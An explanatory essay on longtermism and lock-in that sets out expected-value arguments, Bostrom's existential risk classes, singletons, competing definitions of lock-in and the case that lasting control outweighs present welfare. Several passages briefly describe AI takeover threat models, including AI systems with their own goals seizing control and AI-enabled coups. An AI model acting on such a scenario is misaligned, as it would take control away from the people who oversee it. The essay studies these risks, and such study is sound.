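# Lock-in and the concentration of power over the long-term future

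## The long-term view and its basic terms

Some philosophers and AI researchers think the most important thing about the present period is who gains lasting control over the future, and for what ends. They think this matters more than how well people live now. They worry about lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some important feature of the world, and about the concentration of power that could cause it.

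Suppose a world assembly can adopt only one of two measures. One is a health and income policy that makes everyone now alive better off for a century and then has no further effect. The other is a world constitution that no later generation can amend. If the constitution held, its clauses on who may rule and who counts as a citizen would still apply ten thousand years later, to people who had no say in them. But most people would rank the policy far higher, since the constitution might change nobody's life in its first year.

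Real constitutions create a weak form of lock-in. The particular group of men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have written a different one. Beckstead (2013) observes in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* that it is hard to change now that law and politics have developed around it. He expects it to affect American policy, not forever, but for the foreseeable future.

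### Expected value and longtermism

Comparing the policy with the constitution requires weighing a certain benefit against an uncertain one. The usual method is to compare their expected values. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue that is certain to save 100 people has an expected value of 100 lives. A rescue with a 1% chance of saving 20,000 people has an expected value of 200 lives, so it ranks higher, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

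In an example with invented numbers, the policy does one unit of good. The constitution improves each century by a tenth of a unit and has a 1% chance of lasting a million years, or 10,000 centuries. Ignoring the cases where it fails early, its expected value is 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10 units, ten times that of the policy. If its chance of survival is instead one in ten thousand, its expected value falls to 0.1 units, a tenth of the policy's. The comparison therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure directly. If the constitution makes each century worse, its expected value is negative.

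Some people also distrust expected value when the probabilities are tiny. Beckstead, who relies on it, admits that the simplest assumptions supporting his thesis lead to what he calls fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. He says he has no solution to this problem.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, apply it to institutions, where they think the case is more robust than for individual action. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, describe strong longtermism as the view that long-run impact is the most important feature of today's most important decisions. A legislature that accepted only the weaker view might add an expiry date to a treaty on property in space for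 the sake of later generations, but still spend most of its budget on present needs.

Critics tend to have the strong view in mind, and objections to it do not refute the weaker view. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, defines longtermism in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions, so that the probability of extinction gets more weight than building a hospital.

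Strong longtermism is a narrower view than its name suggests. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill separate an axiological claim, about which options are best, from a deontic one, about what people ought to do. Beckstead argues only about good and bad consequences, and leaves aside justice, special obligations and how much the present generation must sacrifice. He also doesn't want everyone to think about the far future all the time. He gives the analogy of a financial trader, who may earn more by following simple rules than by calculating the expected return on every transaction.

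Versions of the view also differ in how many decisions they cover. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form. On the expansive form, there are many ways to improve the far future, and these determine the value of our options in nearly every choice we face. Greaves and Tarsney reach no firm conclusion about which form is more plausible.

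### Trajectory and existential catastrophe

The constitution in the example would change the world's trajectory, which is the course civilisation takes over the long run, including how good it is at each time. Beckstead suggests picturing a trajectory as a set of graphs over time, with one showing wealth, another happiness, and another how well things are going overall.

Curing a child's blindness has proximate benefits, which are fairly predictable and arrive soon. It may also speed up development slightly, because the child grows up to be more productive. A speed-up moves the world along the same path a little sooner, whereas a trajectory change alters the path. Edison's light bulb was mainly a speed-up, since somebody else would have invented one later. The rise of Christianity is a better candidate for a trajectory change, because the exact morality it spread was an accident of history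 and still influences the world today.

Beckstead counts preventing extinction as an extreme case of trajectory change. In discussing lock-in, it is more useful to limit the term to lasting changes in how good the future is, excluding changes in whether there is a future.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe occurs when such a risk comes true. Examples would be an asteroid that killed everyone or a global totalitarian regime that nobody could ever escape. MacAskill and Assadi add a case in which AI systems take control, create a future of almost no value and keep some humans alive, much as people have conserved giant pandas.

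Extinction is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity whatever anyone does. Only early extinction is a catastrophe in a sense that could matter to a decision.

Bostrom sorts existential risks into four classes:

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before technological maturity, the point at which its productivity and its control over nature are close to the feasible maximum.
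- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches that point.
- **Flawed realization:** humanity reaches it in a way that is dismally flawed and beyond repair.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches it with good prospects and later loses them for good.

A permanent world regime could count as stagnation if it blocked new technology, or as flawed realization if it used mature technology badly. Deciding whether a future is flawed takes a value judgement, as Bostrom accepts, while extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same permanent government was an existential catastrophe. Even if everyone agreed on what future to wish for and a perfectly reliable genie offered to grant it, Bostrom thinks there would still be a serious existential risk of choosing badly.

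### Singletons

A permanent world regime is an example of a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) requires that this agency be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a self-enforcing moral code that everyone followed could qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

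A singleton could benefit many people or only a few. A democratic singleton need not involve power concentration, in which a small group of people holds largely unchecked power over everyone else. Bostrom's argument for a good singleton is that it could stop arms races and other contests that no single state can end alone. His main argument against a singleton is that a bad one would leave no other states to overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reformers. He thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton at some point. He also thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies could prevent any internal challenge, but he does not estimate how likely this is.

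### AGI and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. A program that drafts contracts better than any lawyer but cannot negotiate them is not AGI. Cost matters as much as skill, because employers would keep hiring chemists if a system that matched them cost a thousand times their salary.

An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, followed soon by rapid technological change. MacAskill described it roughly this way in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

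The argument that an intelligence explosion could happen starts from research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They estimated in early 2025 that running an AI model of a given ability was becoming about ten times more efficient each year, while the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these rates would let the number of AI "researchers" grow 25-fold a year. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes only a small share of it. But if AI effort came to equal human effort, at 1 unit each, and the trend continued for another year, total effort would rise about thirteenfold, from 2 units to about 26.

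MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that advanced AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They expect this progress to be uneven, with mathematics moving faster than particle physics, which has to wait for slow and expensive experiments. Their conclusion depends on current trends in AI lasting until it matches human researchers, though they expect gains in AI training to slow over the coming decade.

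To show why speed matters, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compresses the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, their decision would probably have been quite different and much riskier. If an intelligence explosion came, people might have to write the rules for lasting institutions at about that pace.

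AlgorithmWatch, citing MacAskill and Moorhouse, objects that leading proponents of AI treat AGI as inevitable. The objection has some merit against anyone who assumes that a growth trend will continue on a fixed timetable. It applies less well to MacAskill's later work, because he and Assadi list international agreements and limits on computing power among the ways to postpone AGI.

### How the idea developed

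Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced the category of existential risk. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated that each second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. He nevertheless concluded that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up settlement. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could delay settlement only by years or decades, so cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. *What is a Singleton?* then supplied the term "singleton" for a world under one highest authority and raised the possibility that such an order would never end.

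Beckstead's 2013 thesis widened the aim from humanity's survival to its whole trajectory, including small persistent changes in norms and political systems. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) is about existential risk, and MacAskill refers readers to it in *Better Futures* (2025) on how likely humanity is to survive.

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) brought the long-term view to general readers and gave a chapter to value lock-in, where the values held by all powerful actors become locked in. It opens with a thought experiment in which the reader lives every human life in order, from prehistory to the end of time, with most of that combined life still ahead. A reviewer in *The Philosopher* questioned the framing, arguing that we owe things to people, not to stretches of time. This objection applies more to the title than to the argument, since people will live in the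 future. But whether we owe anything to people who may never exist is disputed.

In the same year, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed statements of values and to build institutions that would competently pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They left open whether anyone will do this.

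Forethought, a research organisation, has published much of the work since. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considered both AI takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals take control from humans, and human takeover by whoever controls superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* also features *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power.

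MacAskill argued in *Better Futures* that improving the futures in which humanity survives is about as high a priority as survival. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay in that series, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to things other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. This is his personal judgement, and he says he is not confident that the events behind it will occur. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, he and Assadi argued against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

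### The questions in dispute

These writers disagree with their critics, and sometimes with one another, about whether lasting influence over the future outweighs the welfare of people alive now, whether advanced AI makes lock-in feasible, and whether concentrated power is a risk separate from extinction.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. An engineer might be convinced that AI could keep an institution running for a million years and still think that reducing hunger this year should take priority. A longtermist might give the far future enormous weight but doubt that anything done this century will still affect it. Beckstead calls his arguments highly speculative and says he does not have great confidence in his thesis.

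The question about concentrated power depends partly on how bad a small group's rule would be. Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent tyranny that ruined nearly everything of value would be an existential catastrophe, even if billions of people lived under it. The definition would not cover a permanent oligarchy that made every later century 5% worse, because the loss would not be drastic. Over a long enough future, however, that 5% could add up to more than any benefit the century-long policy could bring.

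## What lock-in means

Some writers use "lock-in" for things nobody can change, and others for things nobody is going to change. An oligarchy whose members meet every year with the legal power to dissolve it, but never will because each of them enjoys ruling, would be locked in only in the second sense.

### Four definitions

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) defines lock-in as key aspects of the future becoming "almost impossible to change". *Value lock-in*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, similarly describes values that "can no longer be altered". Ord describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which could include a world without humans, one where civilisation has collapsed for good, and one where it survives in a terrible form.

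Finnveden and colleagues object that a definition like this has to specify who would make the change and what options they have. This is difficult if somebody created the relevant agents to dislike certain changes. For example, the founders of a state might design its judges to be devoted to the constitution and also give them the legal power to strike it down. The judges could legally change the constitution, but their devotion might mean that in another sense they can't. MacAskill objects that the definition misses some central cases, in which powerful people could change their views and alter society but never do.

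In *Value lock-in notes* (2021), the physicist Jess Riedel defines values as locked in if AGI runs a singleton and its values don't change. This definition avoids the question of ability and makes clear whose values matter and what would count as a change. But it leaves out anything that becomes fixed without a single authority, and any feature of the world other than values. Riedel later helped write the broader definition in *AGI and lock-in*.

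On that broader definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Nobody has to hold the feature in place. It can be locked in before it exists, if events have already largely settled how it will turn out.

Finnveden and colleagues define the uncertainty in terms of what they call pseudo-objective probability, which is roughly the probability an observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating the weather and the DNA of future people as random. They use this definition because if the uncertainty were only somebody's ignorance, a good forecaster could lock in the future by publishing a forecast.

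The definition also requires the future to be uncertain before lock-in. If humanity were almost certain to die out within a million years, or if moral reflection always led intelligent beings to the same goal, there would be little uncertainty for any event to remove. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that lasting institutions with many different goals are feasible, so they accept that someone could reasonably argue that the world will probably end up in extinction or moral convergence anyway.

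They also admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a person who rashly locks in a current best guess from a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has reflected so much that it is unlikely to change its mind. Ord's definition can separate the two, because the thoughtful society can still change course.

MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows of, but prefers to talk about persistent path-dependence. An effect has to meet three conditions:

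- It could easily not have occurred if history had gone differently.
- It should, in expectation, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.
- It should change the expected value of future civilisation, even in the very distant future.

While drafting his essay, he found that the term "lock-in" confused people. He also thinks it can lead them to underestimate how much they could achieve through trajectory changes, so he uses it only as a simplification for large amounts of path-dependence. The drawback of his approach is that it also counts smaller effects. A treaty that raised the chance of good government over the rest of history from 50% to 55% could meet all his conditions but would not count as lock-in by Ord's standard.

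### An example with numbers

Suppose powerful actors will eventually settle on one of four value systems, each with a 25% chance. In information theory, entropy measures uncertainty as the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all outcomes, where *p* is each outcome's probability. Here the entropy is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits.

Then one side wins a war, and the odds become 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%. The favourite now contributes about 0.20 bits and the other three together about 0.65 bits, so about 0.85 bits remain. The war has removed more than half of the uncertainty. This calculation only illustrates the idea of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who don't measure lock-in this way.

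Other events could have removed more or less:

| Odds after the event | Entropy remaining |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2.00 bits |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 1.92 bits |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 1.36 bits |
| 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.85 bits |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.24 bits |

The first change in the odds looks like ordinary path-dependence and the last row looks like lock-in, but no number between them marks the boundary. MacAskill likewise points out that nobody has said exactly how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". Even the 85% case is debatable, because if a 5% chance is non-trivial, all four value systems are still possible and the definition isn't met.

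Entropy also doesn't measure how good the outcomes are. Suppose two of the four value systems would produce futures worth 100 and the other two would produce futures worth nothing, so the expected value is 50. An event that rules out the two worthless systems leaves 1 bit of entropy and raises the expected value to 100. An event that rules out one good system and one worthless one also leaves 1 bit, but keeps the expected value at 50. Only the first event meets MacAskill's condition about expected value. The two definitions can therefore give different results, although he treats lock-in as little more than a large amount of predictable path-dependence.

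### Hard cases

The definitions give different answers in six cases:

| Case | Almost impossible to change | Singleton with stable values | Large fall in uncertainty | Persistent path-dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A dictator who could give up power but never will | Unclear | Yes, if he rules the world | Yes | Yes |
| A reflective society that is open but unlikely to change its mind | No | Only if it is a singleton | Yes | Yes, if it could easily have turned out otherwise |
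| Endless boom and bust | Yes, if nobody can end it | No | Yes | Yes, if it changes the future's expected value |
| American or Chinese hegemony followed by great change | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Settlers leaving in all directions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if it changes the future's expected value |

Finnveden and colleagues list extinction as an example of lock-in, though it is less obvious what extinction would lock in. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation eventually. In that case, extinction would lock in the absence of humans but not of civilisation.

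The **dictator** is hard to fit into Ord's definition because he can change the regime and his subjects can't. *AGI and lock-in* allows for this case, since it describes how an institution can be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. If he is almost certain never to resign, that exception adds little uncertainty. More futures remain open if he might resign or reconsider his values. *Persistent Path-Dependence* still counts his rise to power as a clear case of path-dependence. He may well want to entrench himself, and he need never hear an opposing view, so both resignation and serious reflection are less likely than under a freer government.

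A reflective society might lock in its procedures and leave their results open. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist all but a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. But the results might settle too. People could deliberate for hundreds of years and slowly become more confident in their values, until they were very unlikely ever to move far from them. There might then be no exact moment when value lock-in happened. Lock-in is also hard to date in MacAskill's example of the US Founding Fathers. If the United States won a race to superintelligence and based lasting institutions on its liberal ideas, part of the lock-in would have happened when the founders wrote the Constitution and part centuries later.

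On the simplest definition, a locked-in state is one that society will very probably stay in. MacAskill compares such a state to an absorbing state in a Markov process, a mathematical model in which a system moves between states with set probabilities. A system that enters an absorbing state has no chance of leaving it. This definition works badly for a world that alternates forever between boom and bust, because neither state is absorbing. One could describe the whole cycle as a single state, but with descriptions that broad, a pleasant and free society that lasted for thousands of years would also count as locked in, and most people wouldn't call it that. The uncertainty definition works better for the boom-and-bust world because it applies to a particular feature of the world. People could predict that the world will still be alternating in a million years, even if they couldn't predict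 whether it will be rich or poor then.

MacAskill uses the example of **hegemony** to show that something important can be settled even if nothing stays the same. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligence, the winner's system of government might later change dramatically, but which country won could still affect how good the future is. To call this lock-in under the uncertainty definition, we have to name the feature that is locked in. How much freedom people will have a million years later is a better candidate than which country won, because every past event is settled once it has happened. If one country's victory raised the chance of a free society from 50% to 60%, that would be path-dependence without much lock-in.

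An event can lock in one feature of the world and leave others open. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of settlers leaving for space in all directions, which they count as lock-in if it makes global coordination permanently infeasible. The settlers could still hold many different values and keep changing them. On the singleton definition, their departure is closer to the opposite of lock-in, because it guarantees that no singleton will ever form.

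Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, uses "lock-in" to mean that key features of society, such as who is in power or which religion dominates, stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. He distinguishes three kinds of future. In one, governments lock in whatever they choose. In another, military competition fills the galaxy with the most productive and aggressive beings, who may do little except strive for resources. In the third, events remain unpredictable.

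The competitive future might not count as lock-in in Karnofsky's sense, because rulers could keep losing power throughout it. It would count under the uncertainty definition, because the character of whoever wins is predictable. Even the unpredictable future could involve some lock-in. Karnofsky suggests that people might have to take specific measures to prevent the other two futures, and if those measures lasted, they would lock in openness.

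### Value lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues are most concerned with global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, all of them hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it.

The definition covers only powerful actors, so a world with millions of dissenters would still count as value lock-in if none of them could gain power. It also allows more than one value system to survive. If two blocs with opposed ideologies divided the world between them, there would be value lock-in if neither ideology was ever likely to be replaced.

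Permanent value lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also use the term for shorter periods, if they last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the long-run future is. Their example is values that hold for a billion years, until the civilisation meets aliens.

Value lock-in doesn't require any person or regime to survive. A religious code could pass intact through a long series of governments that overthrew one another. A party could also rule for ten thousand years without locking in its values, if it changed its doctrine every century. *Persistent Path-Dependence* treats the persistence of values as much more important than the survival of a particular ruler or regime. Values can include instructions for their own revision, so locked-in values might still change over time by following those instructions.

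### Power concentration, stagnation and totalitarianism

Power concentration can be temporary, and a permanent arrangement can leave power dispersed:

| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated power** | Nazi Germany, which Hitler meant to last a thousand years and which fell after 12 | A world dictatorship that nobody can remove and whose rulers never give it up |
| **Dispersed power** | The balance among Europe's great powers after 1815, which broke down in 1914 | Many independent states that keep their borders forever because defence is much easier than conquest |

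Both permanent arrangements lock in something about who holds power. The world of independent states might still have no value lock-in, because revolutions and reforms could continue within each state.

A temporary concentration of power can also have permanent effects. A small committee might rule for a year, write a constitution that nobody could amend, and then disband. Or the rulers might use a short period of power to secure a longer one. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on.

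If the first period lasts ten years and each later period is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods cover about 1.3 million years. With a 95% chance of surviving each period, the leaders have about a 42% chance of surviving all 17. If they instead faced the same 5% risk every ten years, they would have less than a 1% chance of lasting even a thousand years. The 95% figure is invented, and the calculation depends on whether leaders could keep doubling the time for which they were secure.

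Stagnation is one route to lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues think a civilisation that gave up economic growth and technological progress could avoid changes in its values quite easily. This is why they are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years. Over billions of years, stagnation could cut lock-in short, because a civilisation without the technology to leave Earth would end when the planet does. A society could also lock in its values without stagnating, keeping one moral code forever while it invented new machines, grew richer and settled other planets. Technological stagnation alone doesn't guarantee lock-in, because a society whose technology had stopped improving could still change its religion and its rulers.

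**Totalitarianism**, in which a state surveils and controls nearly every part of its subjects' lives, is also neither necessary nor sufficient for lock-in. Nazi Germany was totalitarian but soon fell. A libertarian group might want to create very long-lasting rules against interfering with anyone's freedom. If it succeeded, it would lock in something close to the opposite of totalitarianism.

Even a permanent dictatorship might not be totalitarian. MacAskill thinks that after AGI, people living under a dictator would probably endorse the regime, because somebody would have designed them to. If the dictator knew for certain that they would never rebel, he would not need to watch them.

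## Why lasting influence could outweigh present welfare

The case for giving lasting influence over the future more weight than present welfare has five premises:

1. The welfare of future people counts.
2. There may be very many future people.
3. Some present events change how well future people will fare.
4. Some of those changes last for a very long time.
5. People today can tell, better than by chance, which changes are improvements.

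If all of these are true, the best way to improve the future could do more good, in expectation, than the best way to help people now, though how much more depends on the numbers.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill argue that for the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future (more than about a hundred years from now), and does much more good then than in the near future. They have in mind decisions about how a society or a person spends money that could go to any cause, and about how someone chooses a career.

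### Support for the premises

MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021), in *The moral case for long-term thinking*, observe that an astronomical number of people could exist in the future. They then make the moral claim that all the consequences of our actions matter, whenever they happen. To relate the length of the future to its value, Beckstead imagines dividing history into periods of, say, 100 years, scoring each by how well it goes, and adding up the scores.

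Adding the scores only makes sense if the value of a good century doesn't depend on what happens in other centuries. To defend this assumption, Beckstead imagines that world leaders decide to build a system for deflecting asteroids, mostly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that life on Earth was planted by people who now live in an unreachable part of the universe, and who were once very numerous and all had wonderful lives. If extra good lives mattered less when there had already been many, the leaders would now have less reason to build the system. Beckstead thinks it would be unreasonable for them to change their minds.

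He puts the chance that humanity or its descendants survive for a billion years at 1% or more. If they do, he gives them at least a 1% chance of settling other star systems and lasting 100 trillion years. Together, these figures give an expected future of at least 10 billion years. On this scale, he thinks making the future even one millionth better would be enough for his argument.

Greaves and MacAskill count people instead of years. Their main estimate of the expected number of future people is 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion, and they also use a lower estimate of 10¹⁸. Their most cautious estimate is 10¹⁴, which assumes ten billion people per century for a million years, with no space settlement and no conscious digital beings. Small chances of a huge future affect these numbers far more than large chances of a short one. A 50% chance of immediate extinction only halves the expected number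 of people, but a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years raises the cautious estimate about a hundredfold.

If the world has not yet entered either of two states that would each persist for an extremely long time, and one is better than the other, anyone who can change the odds between them can have a lasting effect. Human extinction is one such state. Another could arise if an authoritarian country developed superintelligence first, used it to dominate the world, and handed control to an AI successor with the leader's goals.

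Their benchmark for helping people now is bednets against malaria, which save about one life for every $4,000. They compare this with what $100 could achieve elsewhere, measured in lives saved or their equivalent:

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Further asteroid tracking | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
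| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the most cautious population estimate, only AI work does better than bednets. The table's AI row assumes that an AI catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening this century and that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill regard both figures as conservative but say there is no hard quantitative evidence on how cost-effective AI safety work is. So anyone who doubts the very large population estimates has to rely on the AI estimate, which has the weakest evidence in the table.

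### The break-even case

These figures mix changes in whether people exist with changes in how well they live. A simpler comparison keeps the size of civilisation fixed.

A civilisation-year is the value of everyone's lives for one year at today's population and welfare. A policy that makes everyone 1% better off for 100 years is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 civilisation-year. The alternative is a reform with a 1-in-10,000 chance of making a civilisation of the same size 1% better off for *T* years. Its expected value is 0.0001 × 0.01 × *T* civilisation-years, so the benefit would have to last a million years for the reform to match the policy. If the benefit lasted 10,000 years, about twice as long as recorded history, the reform would be worth a hundredth as much as the policy.

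*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* (Ord) measures a change like this as the area between two curves, which show how well humanity does over time with and without the change. The policy adds a strip 1% high and 100 years long, while the reform, if it works, adds one of the same height but 10,000 times as long.

Other combinations of probability and duration would also break even:

| Chance that the reform works | Years it must last | Years if the population is ten times larger |
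|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 10 million |

The argument depends mostly on the premise that changes last. Both options improve people's lives by the same percentage, so with equal populations the reform can do more good only by lasting longer. A larger population reduces the time needed, but if most of those people will live thousands of years from now, the reform still has to last until then.

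The argument also depends heavily on telling improvements from mistakes, because the 1-in-10,000 figure is a net one. Suppose a reform is certain to change how well the next million years go by 1%, but could make them better or worse. To match the policy, it needs a 50.005% chance of making them better. An advantage that small seems easy to get but would be almost impossible to verify.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

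Even without the reform, the improvement would often happen later, but the break-even case assumes it never would. In *The significance, persistence, contingency framework* (2022), MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder account for this by treating the value of an event as the product of three factors. Significance is how much value the resulting state of affairs adds per unit of time. Persistence is how long that state lasts. Contingency is the share of that time that is due to the event.

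Suppose, for example, that a treaty bans a cruel practice, and the ban makes the world 1% better for 10,000 years. Without the treaty, another government would have secured the same ban 200 years later. The significance is 0.01 civilisation-years per year, the persistence is 10,000 years, and the contingency is 200/10,000, or 2%. The treaty is therefore worth 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.02 = 2 civilisation-years. Without adjusting for contingency, it would seem to be worth 100.

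The main objection to the premise that present events change how well future people fare is that contingency may be low. Most of a lasting improvement might have happened anyway, in which case the event was closer to a speed-up than to a trajectory change. The objection is weaker against preventing extinction, because humanity is so unlikely to return after going extinct. In the break-even case, a contingency of 50% would mean the reform's effects had to last two million years instead of one million. MacAskill and colleagues present their framework as a useful heuristic and accept that other methods will sometimes work better.

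### From lasting effects to control

The argument so far does not show that control is what matters, because a vaccine, a law or a moral idea could have lasting effects without giving anyone power.

The argument for focusing on control is that it affects many later outcomes, while welfare is enjoyed once. For example, a good harvest feeds people for a year, but a group that controls the land decides who eats every year for as long as it keeps control. Beckstead makes the related argument that if people could fix a future problem now, future people could usually fix it too, unless it has become too hard to fix or their values have changed and they no longer see it as a problem. Which of today's mistakes survive therefore depends partly on who is in charge later and what they want.

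Control is also unusually likely to last, because keeping it serves almost any goal. Greaves and MacAskill point out that more resources would help both a ruler who wanted to build the grandest possible temples and one who wanted to do research. Both would have reason to stop anyone from taking those resources away. A public health programme serves a narrower range of goals, so fewer people have a reason to defend it.

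The value of changing who has control depends on how differently the possible holders would use it, how long they would keep it, and how much the change affects their chances of getting it. If two parties would govern in the same way, future welfare would be the same whichever of them ruled for a million years. If one would make each of those years 1% better than the other would, then raising its chance of winning by 1 in 10,000 is worth the same as the reform in the break-even case. Keeping power serves nearly any goal, which helps explain why rulers hold on to it but gives no reason to expect them to use it well.

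Some of the most lasting effects don't involve anyone being in control. Extinction leaves nobody in charge, and ruthless competition could shape the future even if no competitor could direct it.

Present welfare also affects the long-term future. The break-even case assumes that the policy has no effects after 100 years, which favours the reform. Beckstead uses a calculation he calls speculative to show how large the later effects could be. He supposes a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers over the next century, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that this causes human extinction. If faster development took humanity through the same period in 99 years and made war 1% less likely, the risk of extinction would fall by 1 in 100 million. With 10 billion expected years of civilisation at stake, that reduction is worth 100 years.

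He accepts that someone else might calculate that faster development would lose 100 years, but he thinks the effects on existential risk are unlikely to be negligible. A health policy might therefore have its greatest effect, good or bad, in ways that its designers never considered. Control is a good guide to the long-run stakes only when rivals would use it very differently and keep it for a long time.

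### People who may never exist

Person-affecting views in population ethics hold that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. On a strict version, extinction does not harm the people who would have lived later, because they never exist. It would still be terrible for the people it killed, but the loss of billions of future years would not make it any worse.

This is a serious objection to longtermists who focus on extinction. Beckstead replies that strict views have obviously implausible implications in cases involving human extinction. He also considers moderate views, which give some weight to creating happy people but less than to helping people who already exist. A moderate discount doesn't change his conclusion much. If the people affected by the reform counted a tenth as much as people today, the reform would have to last ten million years instead of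 one million to break even.

Trajectory changes seem to avoid the objection, because a large population exists whether or not the change happens. Greaves and MacAskill use this point to defend work on AI. They add that the point holds even if the future will be bad on balance, since a long-lasting civilisation can still be made less bad.

The non-identity problem complicates this argument. A reform that changes history also changes who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. After enough generations, nobody living under the reform would have existed without it, so none of them would be better off than they would otherwise have been. On a narrow person-affecting view, the futures with and without the reform can't be compared.

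Greaves and MacAskill think this makes the narrow view implausible. A "wide" view can pair each person in one future with a person in the other and compare how well their lives go. Climate policy gives a reason to prefer a view like this. Most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people who haven't been born, and any serious policy will change who is born. Someone who thinks governments should protect these people from warming can't easily say that a permanent tyranny would be no worse for future people than a free society.

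### Discounting

An objector could also accept that future people count but give their welfare less weight the later they live, which is called pure time preference. This differs from discounting a future payment on the grounds that its recipients will be richer and need it less.

Beckstead borrows an example from Derek Parfit in which someone buries broken glass in a forest. In one version, a child steps on it after 10 years, and in another, a child suffers the same injury after 110 years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the earlier injury counts as more than a hundred times worse, which Beckstead finds very implausible.

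Even a low discount rate would defeat the argument. At 1% a year, a benefit that lasted forever would be worth only about 1.6 times as much as the same benefit lasting 100 years, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of a permanent benefit could not match the policy. The reform could match the policy only if the rate were about 0.0001% a year or less. Greaves and MacAskill accept that a rate of zero, or very close to it, is almost essential to their argument.

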